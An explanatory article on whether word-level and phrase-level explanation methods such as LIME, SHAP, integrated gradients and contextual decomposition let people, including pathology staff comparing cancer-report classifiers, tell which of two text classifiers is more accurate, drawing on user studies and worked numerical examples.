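# Can explanations show experts which of two text classifiers is more accurate?

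## What does it mean to choose between two classifiers by their explanations?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of several categories. Hospitals and cancer registries, the public bodies that count cancer cases in a region, use classifiers on pathology reports, in which a pathologist describes a tissue sample in free text and gives a diagnosis. Most current classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples. What they learn is a large set of numbers, and people cannot tell from those numbers why a classifier gave a particular answer. Explanation methods try to show why by marking the words, or combinations of words, that moved the classifier towards its answer. Since 2016 researchers have tested whether people can use these explanations to tell which of two classifiers is more accurate.

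Suppose a pathology department must choose between two classifiers, A and B, that label each report cancer or no cancer. The staff are end users: they will use the labels but did not build the classifiers. The developer quotes an accuracy, the share of new cases labelled correctly, of 96% for A and 93% for B. Developers estimate accuracy on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled cases not used in training. The department can also look at explanations. The usual kind is a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input (here each word) for its effect on one prediction. In "invasive ductal carcinoma of the left breast", the word "carcinoma" might get a high score towards cancer and "left" a score near zero. Can the staff compare A's and B's scores on a handful of reports and tell which classifier will make fewer mistakes on their own reports?

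Registries use this kind of software. Martina, Ventura and Frasconi (2020), in *Classification of cancer pathology reports*, trained classifiers on reports from Tuscany, and the best one picked the right tumour site out of 61 in 90.3% of test reports. Kentucky's state registry has had two classifiers for separating the reports it must record from the rest, and Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared them in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*. Both use a neural network design from 2019. Large language models have not replaced it there, and Hands and colleagues attribute this to strict privacy rules, limited hardware and the lack of validation methods that scale.

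### Why a test score may not be enough

The developers of Kentucky's first classifier had trained it on the Seattle registry's reports, and it was 98.6% accurate on Seattle data. In Kentucky it flagged so many irrelevant reports that the manual workload rose substantially. Hands and colleagues then trained the same kind of network from scratch on Kentucky reports and tested both versions on about 418,000 held-out Kentucky reports. The Seattle version wrongly flagged 18.3% of the reports that didn't need recording and missed 1.0% of those that did, compared with 9.7% and 0.3% for the Kentucky version. These rates work out to an accuracy of roughly 88% for the Seattle version and 94% for the Kentucky version.

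The labels on the test reports bias this comparison. The Seattle classifier itself had labelled about half of the reports "nothing to record", and nobody had checked them, so any case it missed there counts as a correct answer. On the reports that a person had labelled, the Seattle version's false alarm rate was 81.9% and the Kentucky version's was 29.0%, but this subset is biased against the Seattle version, since many of the reports were included only because the Seattle classifier had flagged them. The Kentucky version did better on both the full test set and this subset.

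Local wording is a plausible cause, though Hands and colleagues assume this without testing it directly. They also found that the false alarm rate varied between facilities within Kentucky, regardless of how many reports a facility sent. *ELM* (2025), a paper on software that sorts registry reports into tumour groups, gives the example of "skin of left lateral breast". The phrase refers to a skin biopsy, but a program that has learned to link "breast" with breast cancer will misclassify it. If the program's developers worked with a laboratory that handled few skin samples, the fault would barely affect their test score. Wording also changes over time. Martina and colleagues tested on the most recent fifth of their reports so that the score would reflect changes in style or medical knowledge, which a randomly drawn test set would hide.

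A test set can also share a flaw with the training data, so that a classifier scores well by exploiting it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the best-known case, in which two classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The first was trained on the original posts and the second on a copy with many of the words that would be useless elsewhere removed. The first scored 94.0% on held-out posts and the second 88.6%, but on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. The first classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism class. The paper also mentions a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was heavily correlated with the answer.

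The training and test labels can share the same errors. In Kentucky, both the training labels and many of the test labels come from staff who sort incoming reports quickly and are told not to miss any reportable ones. Independent reviewers carefully checked 300 reports labeled "reportable" and overturned 62 of the labels. The Kentucky classifier had agreed with the original label in 61 of those 62 cases, and all 61 had counted as correct on the test set.

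Finally, many departments have no labelled reports of their own to test classifiers on. Kentucky used 1.38 million labelled reports to build its classifier, about 70% of them for training. Auditing just 600 reports took two independent readers and a third to settle their disagreements. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, say that explanations that expose a poor model would be most useful when labelled data is lacking.

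These are reasons to want something besides the published score, but they don't show that explanations provide it. In Kentucky, a count of errors on labelled reports showed which classifier was better.

### The model selection task

Researchers test explanations for this purpose with a model selection task, in which participants see explanations from two models and say which model is more accurate. The experimenter knows the answer from labelled data that the participants never see. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a version with the newsgroup classifiers. People recruited online saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with six marked words in each, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world.

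Someone who guesses will be right half the time, so explanations have helped only if people do reliably better than 50%. Showing that they do takes a fair number of choices, because a person who tosses a coin for each of ten pairs will get seven or more right about 17% of the time. The department chooses only once, so if people in its position succeed 70% of the time, three departments in ten will install the worse program.

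Small differences in study design change what a right answer shows. If participants can see which predictions are correct, they may count them and ignore the explanations. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) guarded against this by showing two examples per question, one that only the first model got right and one that only the second got right. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used texts to which both models gave the same label, so that only the marked words differed. They asked which model was "more reasonable" and scored answers from −1 to 1 by correctness and confidence, so guessing would average 0. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had participants choose among three image classifiers that agreed on every image shown, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

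The size of the accuracy gap between the two models also matters, as does how the experimenter produced it. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) paired a high-performing model with a low-performing one and, separately, with a medium one, which is a much harder choice. Singh and colleagues made their weaker text model by scrambling a quarter of the better model's internal weights, which cut its accuracy on film-review sentences from 85.8% to 79.8%. People choosing a classifier in practice would not be offered a scrambled one. Two competently built classifiers that differ by a few points may make errors that look much more alike, so success on an artificial pair is weak evidence about that choice.

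The 50% baseline is also right only for people who have nothing else to go on. Our department has two quoted accuracies. If those are sound, picking the higher one will nearly always be correct, and explanations could easily make the choice worse. With the newsgroup pair, picking the higher score is always wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated the case between these by building pairs of classifiers whose validation scores were within 0.1% of each other but whose accuracy on the final test data differed by at least 5%. If explanations are useful for choosing a model, it is for pairs like these. How often a real buyer faces such a pair is unknown.

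### Three tasks that resemble it

Most experiments on explanations do not ask people to choose a model. One common task, called simulatability, is to predict what a model will output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two forms of it. In forward simulation, people see an input with its explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they predict how the output will change when the input does. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran such tests with human users and with language models standing in for them.

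Another task is to spot a single wrong prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues drew the relevant distinction between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. In decision-making studies, people see a case with the model's output and explanation, then give their own answer. Researchers measure how accurate people are with the model's help.

A single report is enough to show how these tasks differ. It reads, "History of breast carcinoma. Current biopsy negative for malignancy," so the right label is no cancer. Classifier A marks "carcinoma" and returns cancer, while classifier B marks "negative" and returns no cancer. A pathologist could have predicted both outputs from the marked words, and she sees at once that A is wrong. She can also label the report correctly herself with either program, because she can read it. She therefore succeeds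 at all three tasks, and judging by this report alone, she would choose B.

But B reacts to "negative" wherever it occurs, including in "margins negative", which pathologists write when they have found a tumour but the edges of the removed tissue are clear of it. Over the next 1,000 reports, A makes 40 errors and B makes 70. She could not learn from her three successes how common each kind of phrase is, and which classifier is more accurate depends on those frequencies.

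Experiments have also found that people can often guess a model's prediction from an explanation but fail to pick the better of two models. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested LIME, an attribution method that scores words by removing some of them and recording how the output changes, on two of their tasks. When people saw only the marked words and had to guess the class the model had predicted, LIME scored 0.69 on product reviews and 0.70 on scientific abstracts, out of a maximum of 1. When people had to pick the better of two models, it scored −0.02 and 0.03, which is chance level. Some of this very large difference may come from the choice of texts, since the first task used only predictions in which the model had more than 90% confidence.

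In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared two tasks, predicting an AI's answer and making the decision oneself. A simulated AI judged the fat content of meals in photographs and explained its answers with either similar meals or a list of recognised ingredients. People who had to predict the AI's answer were right 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation. People who had to judge the fat content themselves also did about equally well overall with both, but when the AI was wrong, 63% of their answers were right with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists. A researcher who had run only the prediction task would have concluded that the choice of explanation made no difference. These percentages are weak evidence about pathology software, because the AI was simulated and its explanations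 were not word scores, but the warning about swapping one task for another is general.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) takes that warning seriously. It distinguishes several ways an explanation can be useful and tests each in a separate experiment, but none of the experiments involves choosing between two models.

### Choosing well and trusting more

The claim that explanations help people choose the better model often appears alongside the claim that people like explanations, feel that they understand the model, or trust it more. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 user studies and sorted what they measured into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of person and AI. Explanations increased people's sense that they understood a model, but had mixed effects on trust and on tests of actual understanding.

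Singh and colleagues measured both things in one survey, and their design shows why the results need separate readings. For the trust questions, participants ranked four kinds of explanation by how much trust in the model each one inspired. Every explanation came from the more accurate model, and every example was one that this model had labelled correctly. More trust was therefore always the appropriate response. The ranking cannot reveal whether the same style of explanation would have raised trust in the weakened model just as much, and for a department comparing A with B that is the whole problem. (Whether people's reliance on a system matches how often it is right goes by the name of trust calibration.)

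People can prefer an explanation, or rate it as useful, even when it does not help them judge an AI correctly. In the meal experiment of Buçinca and colleagues, people who made their own judgements trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of people's choices separately from their answers to a 13-item questionnaire. Among participants who had LIME explanations but no chatbot to answer questions about them, 36% of choices were right before a 15-minute reading session and 32% after it, where guessing gives 33%. They rated the usefulness of the explanations at 5.4 out of 7 before the session and 5.1 after it. This group had only about five members, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The images should have made the choice easier, because Zhang and colleagues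 had picked cases in which the more accurate models gave more reasonable-looking explanations. They did this because, as they note, explanations do not always contain anything that would help with the choice.

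## How are explanations made from single words and from word combinations?

Most explanation methods alter or remove part of a text and record how the classifier's output changes. A classifier computes a score for each category and returns the category with the highest score as its label. Explanation methods usually track the score. Below, a positive score favours cancer and a negative score favours no cancer.

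In an invented example, a classifier gives the phrase "no evidence of carcinoma" in a report a score of −1.5. It gives "carcinoma" alone 2.0, "no evidence of" alone −0.2, and a blank text 0. These scores are sensible, since "no evidence of" has very little effect until it has something to negate. A single-word explanation must reduce the four scores to one for "carcinoma" and one for "no evidence of" (treated here as a single word), and the methods do this differently.

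### Removing words: occlusion and LIME

Occlusion, the simplest method, removes one word from the full text and scores that word by the resulting change in the classifier's output. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) did this by setting the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network to zero, then measuring the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. A negative score means that the network does better without the word. In the unfavourable film review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", the word "revelatory" scored −0.90 because it pulled the network towards the wrong label. Such scores are good for finding errors, but calculating them requires the correct label. A department without labelled reports can only measure the change in the probability of the label the classifier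 chose.

In the invented phrase, removing "carcinoma" changes the score from −1.5 to −0.2, so the word gets a score of −1.3. Removing "no evidence of" changes it from −1.5 to 2.0, so those words get −3.5. Occlusion therefore marks "carcinoma" as evidence against cancer, which is counterintuitive but arithmetically correct, because the word does lower the score of this phrase. The two scores also add up to −4.8, although the phrase scored only −1.5. Removing either part destroys the negation, so occlusion counts the effect of the negation twice. Repetition can have the opposite effect and make scores too small. If "carcinoma" appears in both the diagnosis and the comment, removing either one may change almost nothing, and then both get scores near zero.

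LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used to mark words in their newsgroup experiment, makes thousands of copies of the text, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It gives more weight to copies closer to the original, so a copy missing two words counts for more than one missing thirty. (The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.) It then fits a linear model, which predicts the classifier's output by adding up one number for each word that is present. LIME limits this model to a handful of words so that a person can understand it, and the numbers for those words are the explanation. Using 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction from a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

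eli5's *TextExplainer*, a tutorial for a software library, applies LIME to a newsgroup post about kidney stones. The classifier had put the probability of the medical category at 99.5%. Deleting "kidney", "stones", "medication", "pain" and two other highlighted words brought it down to 37.6%, so the explanation had found words that mattered.

The linear model only approximates the classifier, sometimes poorly. The tutorial checks it by counting how often the two give the same label on new altered copies of the text, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. For the kidney-stone post, the agreement was 98.6%. The tutorial then builds a classifier that chooses the medical category if the text contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. LIME identified "medication" but missed the rule about length, and the drop in agreement to 79% revealed the failure. A third classifier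 used runs of four or five characters instead of whole words. Agreement was 92% and the highlighted words looked reasonable, but the classifier's weights, which the tutorial could inspect directly, showed that it worked differently. LIME had deleted only whole words, so its copies were not varied enough to expose the difference.

The invented phrase has only four possible copies. If all four count equally, the best linear model gives "carcinoma" a weight of 0.35 and "no evidence of" a weight of −1.85, and its prediction for each copy is off from the true score by 0.825. No linear model can fit all four scores exactly, because a linear model gives a word the same effect whatever words surround it.

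### Sharing out the score: Shapley values and integrated gradients

Occlusion and LIME do not guarantee that the word scores add up to the output. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, do. Add the words to a blank text one at a time, note how much the score changes as each word arrives, and average these changes over every possible order of arrival. If "carcinoma" arrives first it adds 2.0, and "no evidence of" then subtracts 3.5. If "no evidence of" arrives first it subtracts 0.2, and "carcinoma" then subtracts a further 1.3. The averages are 0.35 for "carcinoma" and −1.85 for "no evidence of", and they sum to −1.5, the score of the phrase. For a text of M words, the Shapley value of word i is

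$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where S runs over every set of words that leaves out word i, and f(S) is the score when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S arrive before word i.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used SHAP software on this formula. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive word scores with three properties. The scores, plus a constant for the blank text, sum to the output. Absent words score zero. If the classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score does not fall. LIME's usual weighting of the copies breaks at least one of these conditions. Lundberg and Lee derived another weighting that makes LIME's regression return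 Shapley values. This weighting forces the linear model to be exact for the blank text and the full text. In the invented phrase, the linear model is then wrong only on the two separate parts, by 1.65 each.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because each extra word doubles the number of word sets, and twenty words give more than a million. The software therefore works from a sample of these sets or treats neighbouring words as blocks. It also needs a substitute for each missing word. Lundberg and Lee define the score of an incomplete text as the average score over the ways of filling the gaps. To compute this, they usually assume that words occur independently of one another, although words in a sentence are not independent.

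Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, fades the whole text in gradually instead of removing words. It starts from a baseline in which the numbers that represent every word are zero, and moves in a straight line to the real text. At each step it computes the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input number changes. In symbols, with x for the real text, x′ for the baseline and F for the network's output, the score of input number i is

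$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

and adding up the scores of a word's numbers gives the score of the word. The scores sum to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. In practice 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of that difference. The gradient at the real text alone would be cheaper, but it can mislead. Once a network is almost certain of its answer, small changes to the input barely move the output, so even the words that made it certain can have gradients near zero.

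If the invented classifier's score varies smoothly as 2a − 0.2b − 3.3ab, where a and b are the strengths of "carcinoma" and "no evidence of" from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives "carcinoma" 0.35 and "no evidence of" −1.85, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods can also disagree, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. For inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while the Shapley method splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". They had also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to meet certain conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others have found counterexamples to the original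 claims, and proves uniqueness under other sets of conditions. Even with such proofs, someone must still decide which conditions a method should satisfy.

### What single-word scores leave out

The most important fact about "no evidence of carcinoma" is what happens when its parts meet. For two groups of words A and B, the size of this effect, the interaction, is

f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

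which here comes to −1.5 − 2.0 + 0.2 + 0 = −3.3. Shapley values split the interaction equally between the two parts. Each gets −1.65, which turns the 2.0 for "carcinoma" into 0.35 and the −0.2 for "no evidence of" into −1.85.

Another classifier, with no interactions, might give "carcinoma" a score of 0.35 and "no evidence of" a score of −1.85 wherever they occur, and add the scores.

| Text | Interacting classifier | Additive classifier |
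|---|---|---|
| "carcinoma" | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| "no evidence of" | −0.2 | −1.85 |
| "no evidence of carcinoma" | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Shapley value of "carcinoma" in the phrase | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value of "no evidence of" in the phrase | −1.85 | −1.85 |

On this phrase the two classifiers have the same output and the same Shapley explanation, so a pathologist cannot tell them apart by comparing these, even though they are very different programs. The additive classifier gives a plain diagnosis of "carcinoma" a score of only 0.35, so a few words elsewhere in the report that count slightly against cancer could change its prediction to no cancer. If "metastasis" adds nothing to the score, the additive classifier would also miss the tumour in "carcinoma, no evidence of metastasis", because it would again add 0.35 and −1.85.

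Occlusion would distinguish this particular pair, because it gives −1.3 and −3.5 for the interacting classifier and 0.35 and −1.85 for the additive one. But an additive classifier with weights of −1.3 and −3.5 would get the same occlusion scores as the interacting classifier, although its output for the phrase would be −4.8. For any list of word scores that one of these methods produces, some additive classifier would produce the same list, so the list alone cannot show whether a word's effect depends on its neighbours. LIME's error of fit contains a clue, since it is zero for the additive classifier and 0.825 for the interacting one in the equal-weight case, but a reader who sees only marked words does not see the error. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed interactions between inputs.

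### Scoring phrases: contextual decomposition and ACD

One remedy is to occlude whole phrases. But a twenty-word sentence contains 210 phrases of one or more consecutive words, so someone has to choose which to show. Removing long phrases also leaves texts unlike those the classifier trained on.

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) presents contextual decomposition, a method that works inside an LSTM without altering the text. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a text word by word and updates a memory at each step. The user picks a phrase, and the method splits every number in the memory into a part β that comes from the phrase alone and a part γ that involves other words.

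Keeping the two parts separate as the network calculates is difficult. An LSTM multiplies quantities that each contain both parts, and (β + γ)(β′ + γ′) expands into four products. The method keeps β × β′ in the β part, because only that product comes purely from the phrase, and assigns the other three to γ. The network also passes sums through curved functions such as tanh, and the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. For these functions, the method adds the terms in every possible order and gives each term its average effect. This is the Shapley calculation again, but it takes little compute because there are at most four terms. After the last word, the β part yields the phrase's score, and the β and γ parts together reproduce the network's output.

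Murdoch and colleagues measured interactions in negated phrases by subtracting the scores of the negation and of the words it negates from the score of the whole phrase. In film reviews, the interactions for phrases like "isn't a bad film" were clearly separate from those for phrases like "isn't very interesting". With occlusion, the two groups overlapped around zero.

Murdoch and colleagues also compared methods on the phrase "used to be my favorite". Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the older methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. The researchers count this against the older methods, which seems a little harsh given the occlusion result for "carcinoma". The older methods measure a word's effect in context rather than its sentiment by itself, so they should give a positive word a negative score when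 it makes the phrase more negative.

A larger comparison used film reviews containing a long passage whose sentiment is the opposite of the review's overall sentiment. Scores from 0 to 1 measured how well each method separated passages that people had labelled positive from those they had labelled negative. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, a simple gradient method 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Because the scores relied on human labels, a method could score well by matching human readings even where the network, which classified 87.2% of reviews correctly, had processed the passage differently.

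Contextual decomposition is also approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that it cannot compute the exact effect of a word or phrase, because the parts of a text combine non-linearly. Dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words introduces further error.

Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), from Singh and colleagues, chooses phrases by building a tree. It first scores every word by contextual decomposition and selects the highest-scoring word and any with scores close to it. It then extends each selected word or group by one neighbouring word to form candidates. ACD ranks each candidate by its score minus the score of the word or group it extends. It adds the best candidates to the tree and repeats the process until the tree covers the sentence.

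Singh and colleagues illustrate this with "not very good". ACD first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, then adds "not", which makes the whole phrase negative. A tree shows all of these scores at once, with the words at the bottom and the full phrase at the top. Participants judged trees like this in the model selection survey.

The joining rule does not quite measure the interaction defined above, because it does not subtract the added word's own score. For the invented phrase, the rule gives −3.5 for adding "no evidence of" to "carcinoma", whereas the interaction is −3.3. The difference is small here, but a word with a strong effect of its own could join a group it does not interact with.

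ACD can locate an error that would be hard to locate from single-word scores. In one negative review that the network had labelled positive, the tree correctly gave "a great ensemble cast" a positive score and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" a negative one. The score became wrongly positive only where the tree joined the two phrases, which suggests that the network had learned a bad rule for combining them.

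ACD would be poorly suited to some passages in pathology reports because it joins only neighbouring words. In "no dysplasia, high-grade lesion or carcinoma", it cannot link "no" to "carcinoma" without including everything between them. It also needs access to the network's internal calculations, which a vendor may not give, while LIME and occlusion need only the outputs. Singh and colleagues extended contextual decomposition to the layers common in image networks, but many current text classifiers are transformers, whose attention layers would need their own rule. The tree-building step does work with any method that can score a group of words, such as occlusion. However, in tests on images of digits, occlusion's trees changed far more than ACD's when Singh and colleagues made small adversarial changes to the image.

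### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier computed, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. LIME's explanation of the character-based classifier was plausible but not faithful. The explanation that marked "Posting" as a sign of atheism was faithful but implausible, and it was useful because it was so implausible.

Someone who compares two classifiers by the words their explanations mark can judge only whether those words seem like plausible reasons for the predictions. This works if the explanations are faithful, because strange words then suggest that the classifier relies on the wrong evidence. If the explanation method tends to mark sensible words whatever the classifier does, the less accurate classifier will look as good as the more accurate one.

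Researchers usually test faithfulness by masking words in order of importance and measuring how far the predicted probability falls. They reason that masking important words should make it fall quickly. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted such tests, since the probability may fall just because the masked text is unlike anything the network was trained on. They found no empirical test that could separate this effect from a misbehaving network or a faulty explanation, so they argued from mathematical conditions instead.

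### What goes wrong on clinical text

*Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (Miok, Klemen and colleagues, 2025) applied LIME to a transformer trained to predict from a hospital discharge summary whether a patient with kidney stones had stayed longer than the median. The dataset had 467 summaries. In 20 summaries, the researchers deleted the ten words LIME ranked highest, one by one. The classifier's confidence usually fell sharply after the first one or two deletions and changed little after three or four. A doctor who studies all ten words would therefore give weight to several that hardly affect the classifier's confidence.

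The marked words were often uninformative. The most frequent included underscores, numbers, "and", "Your" and "no". Filtering these out brought up more informative words, such as "cystoscopy" and "ureteral", but "no" is a poor choice to filter because it often changes the meaning of a clinical report. Miok and colleagues warn that filtering can remove words that have meaning only within a phrase. They give no accuracy figure for the classifier. It may have relied on underscores and numbers, in which case LIME's explanations correctly described a bad classifier.

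Single-word scores break up medical terms such as "chronic kidney disease", in which "chronic" and "disease" mean little separately. Transformers also split uncommon words into fragments before processing them, so "adenocarcinoma" might become three pieces that a pathologist would not recognise, each with a different score.

Another weakness is that LIME's altered copies can be broken text. Miok and colleagues wrote a short, realistic note about a patient with chest pain and had LIME make 500 altered versions. One began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease", and the classifier still gave a long stay a probability of 77.8%. It scored 86 of the 500 versions above 75%. LIME builds its explanation from the classifier's responses to such text, which may differ from its responses to real notes. However, this example used only one invented note, and the count does not measure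 how far off the final word scores were.

LIME can also mark different words when someone runs it twice on the same report, because it deletes words at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) says users should not overlook this sort of uncertainty. Miok and colleagues list instability among the problems with clinical text, but their evidence is indirect because they did not report repeated runs. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise. The number of altered copies makes a large difference. In the eli5 tutorial's test on single characters, the linear model agreed with the classifier on 56% of altered texts after the default 5,000 copies and on 86% after 50,000. A long report has far more parts to score than a short post, so a number of copies that is adequate for the post may be too low for the report.

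Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, tested whether a language model could do the attribution itself. Their classifier judged whether published medical studies were methodologically rigorous, and they explained its output for 200 of them, deliberately including many uncertain cases. GPT-4o chose which words or fragments to mask and received the classifier's new output each time. After more than ten rounds, it scored every fragment. For comparison, they ran SHAP and integrated gradients on the same texts.

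In the deletion test, masking fragments in order of importance moved the probability in the expected direction by an average of 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for integrated gradients, but only 0.025 and 0.029 for the two versions of the GPT-4o procedure. Giving GPT-4o the words or only their positions made little difference. Both versions scored "pilot" as a sign of rigour, although it counts against a study under the manual appraisal criteria and has a negative score in both standard methods. The GPT-4o procedure was also the slowest and cost about a dollar per text. Zhou and colleagues used a GPT-4o version from November 2024 and one style of prompting, so a newer model might do better.

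The disagreement between the two standard methods is more worrying for a department that wants to use them. SHAP and integrated gradients did equally well in the deletion test, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.37, so methods that look equally faithful can mark quite different words. Part of the gap may come from the baseline for integrated gradients, an empty text to which the classifier gave an 11.7% probability of rigour. Zhou and colleagues warn that such a low starting point can inflate the scores of words that favour rigour. A department would at least have to explain both candidate classifiers with the same method and settings, or it could mistake a difference between methods for a difference between classifiers.

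### Reasons that a language model writes about itself

A large language model can label a report and then write a sentence to explain the label. This differs from all the explanations above, including the GPT-4o scores, which were about another program. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, puts scores for words or spans in one category and generated explanations, including text that a language model writes from scratch, in another.

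An attribution is the result of a fixed calculation on the classifier's outputs or internal numbers, so it depends on how the classifier behaves, even though it may summarize that behavior poorly. A written reason is further output from the same model and is not guaranteed to match the computation behind the label. Suppose a model labels a report "no cancer" and adds that the report says "no evidence of carcinoma". A pathologist would probably give the same reason, but the model's label may still have come from the words "routine screening" at the top of the page. The pathologist could check this with manual occlusion, deleting each phrase in turn and running the model again.

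## Have single-word explanations let people pick the more accurate classifier?

Single-word explanations helped in the newsgroup experiment, where up to 89% of participants chose the better classifier. In a later study of product reviews and scientific abstracts, people with single-word explanations did about as well as guessing. The worse newsgroup classifier relied on words that were obviously irrelevant to its task. The worse classifiers in the later study had no such obvious flaw, because they had only been trained too briefly or on too narrow a range of texts.

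### The newsgroup experiment

The two newsgroup classifiers were of the same kind and treated a post as an unordered collection of words. Ribeiro and colleagues had trained one on the original posts and the other on a copy from which they had removed many unhelpful words by hand. To establish which was better, they collected 819 web pages on Christianity and 819 on atheism. The classifier trained on the cleaned posts labelled 69.0% of these pages correctly, and the other labelled 57.3% correctly. Random guessing would be right on half of them, so people were choosing between a mediocre classifier and a very poor one.

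The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They had a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues varied both how they marked the words and how they chose the six posts each person saw, which made four versions of the experiment, with 100 people in each.

LIME marked the words in two of the versions. In the other two, a simpler "greedy" procedure deleted the word that contributed most to the predicted class, then the next, and so on until the label changed or it reached the limit of six words. The six posts were either random or the result of submodular pick, a procedure that looks for a few posts whose explanations cover the words the classifier uses most. It explains every post first and then gives word j the importance

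$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

where W_ij is the weight of word j in the explanation of post i. If LIME marks "Posting" in 200 posts and "Jesus" in 50, with the same weight each time, "Posting" is twice as important. The procedure then adds posts one at a time, always taking the post whose marked words contribute the most importance not yet covered. Once it has a post with "Posting", another post with only that word marked adds nothing. None of this requires correct labels, so a pathology department could do the same with its own unlabelled reports.

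Ribeiro and colleagues found that 89% of people chose the cleaned classifier when they saw LIME explanations of posts selected by submodular pick, compared with 68% when they saw the greedy procedure's explanations of random posts. In the other two versions, 75% and 80% chose it. LIME did better than the greedy procedure with both ways of selecting posts, and submodular pick did better than random selection with both kinds of explanation. All four results are well above 50%, but with 100 people per version, each percentage has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so a gap of less than about ten points between two versions could be chance.

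### What people would have done without the marked words

All four versions included explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues did not report a version in which people saw the same posts and predictions with no words marked, so the experiment does not directly show how much the marked words helped.

Predictions alone would probably have led people to the wrong classifier, since the flawed one was more accurate on newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%). Someone could check six random posts with known labels, pick the classifier with fewer errors and toss a coin if they tied. If the classifiers' errors were independent, this person would pick the cleaned one only about 39% of the time. In practice both classifiers probably misclassify some of the same posts, which would bring the figure closer to 50%. People in even the weakest version of the experiment did much better.

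People might also have noticed the odd header words just by reading the posts. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt this because, in earlier work, people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup collection and still missed the problem. They add that many researchers had unknowingly published classifiers with this flaw. So the marked words very likely helped, although a fifth group of 100 people, shown the posts without marked words, would have settled it.

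The paper includes one test in which people gave a judgement before and after seeing explanations, but it used photographs and only one classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier at first, and 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. After seeing which parts of each picture had driven the prediction, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. Some of the change may come from looking at the same pictures twice, since no group did so without explanations, but a second look alone would not easily explain the rise from 12 to 25.

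### Why single words exposed the flaw

The flawed newsgroup classifier scored well on held-out posts because they came from the same newsgroups as the training posts and had the same kind of headers. A web page introducing the method, *LIME*, shows how a different classifier, made of many decision trees, labelled one post atheist with a probability of 0.57. The header word "Host" contributed 0.14 of this and "NNTP", the name of the system that carries newsgroup posts, contributed 0.12. Without the two words, the probability would be about 0.31 and the label would change. Removing the headers does not solve the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the flawed classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often. Web pages about religion have neither the headers nor the names, so the classifier could not rely on them there.

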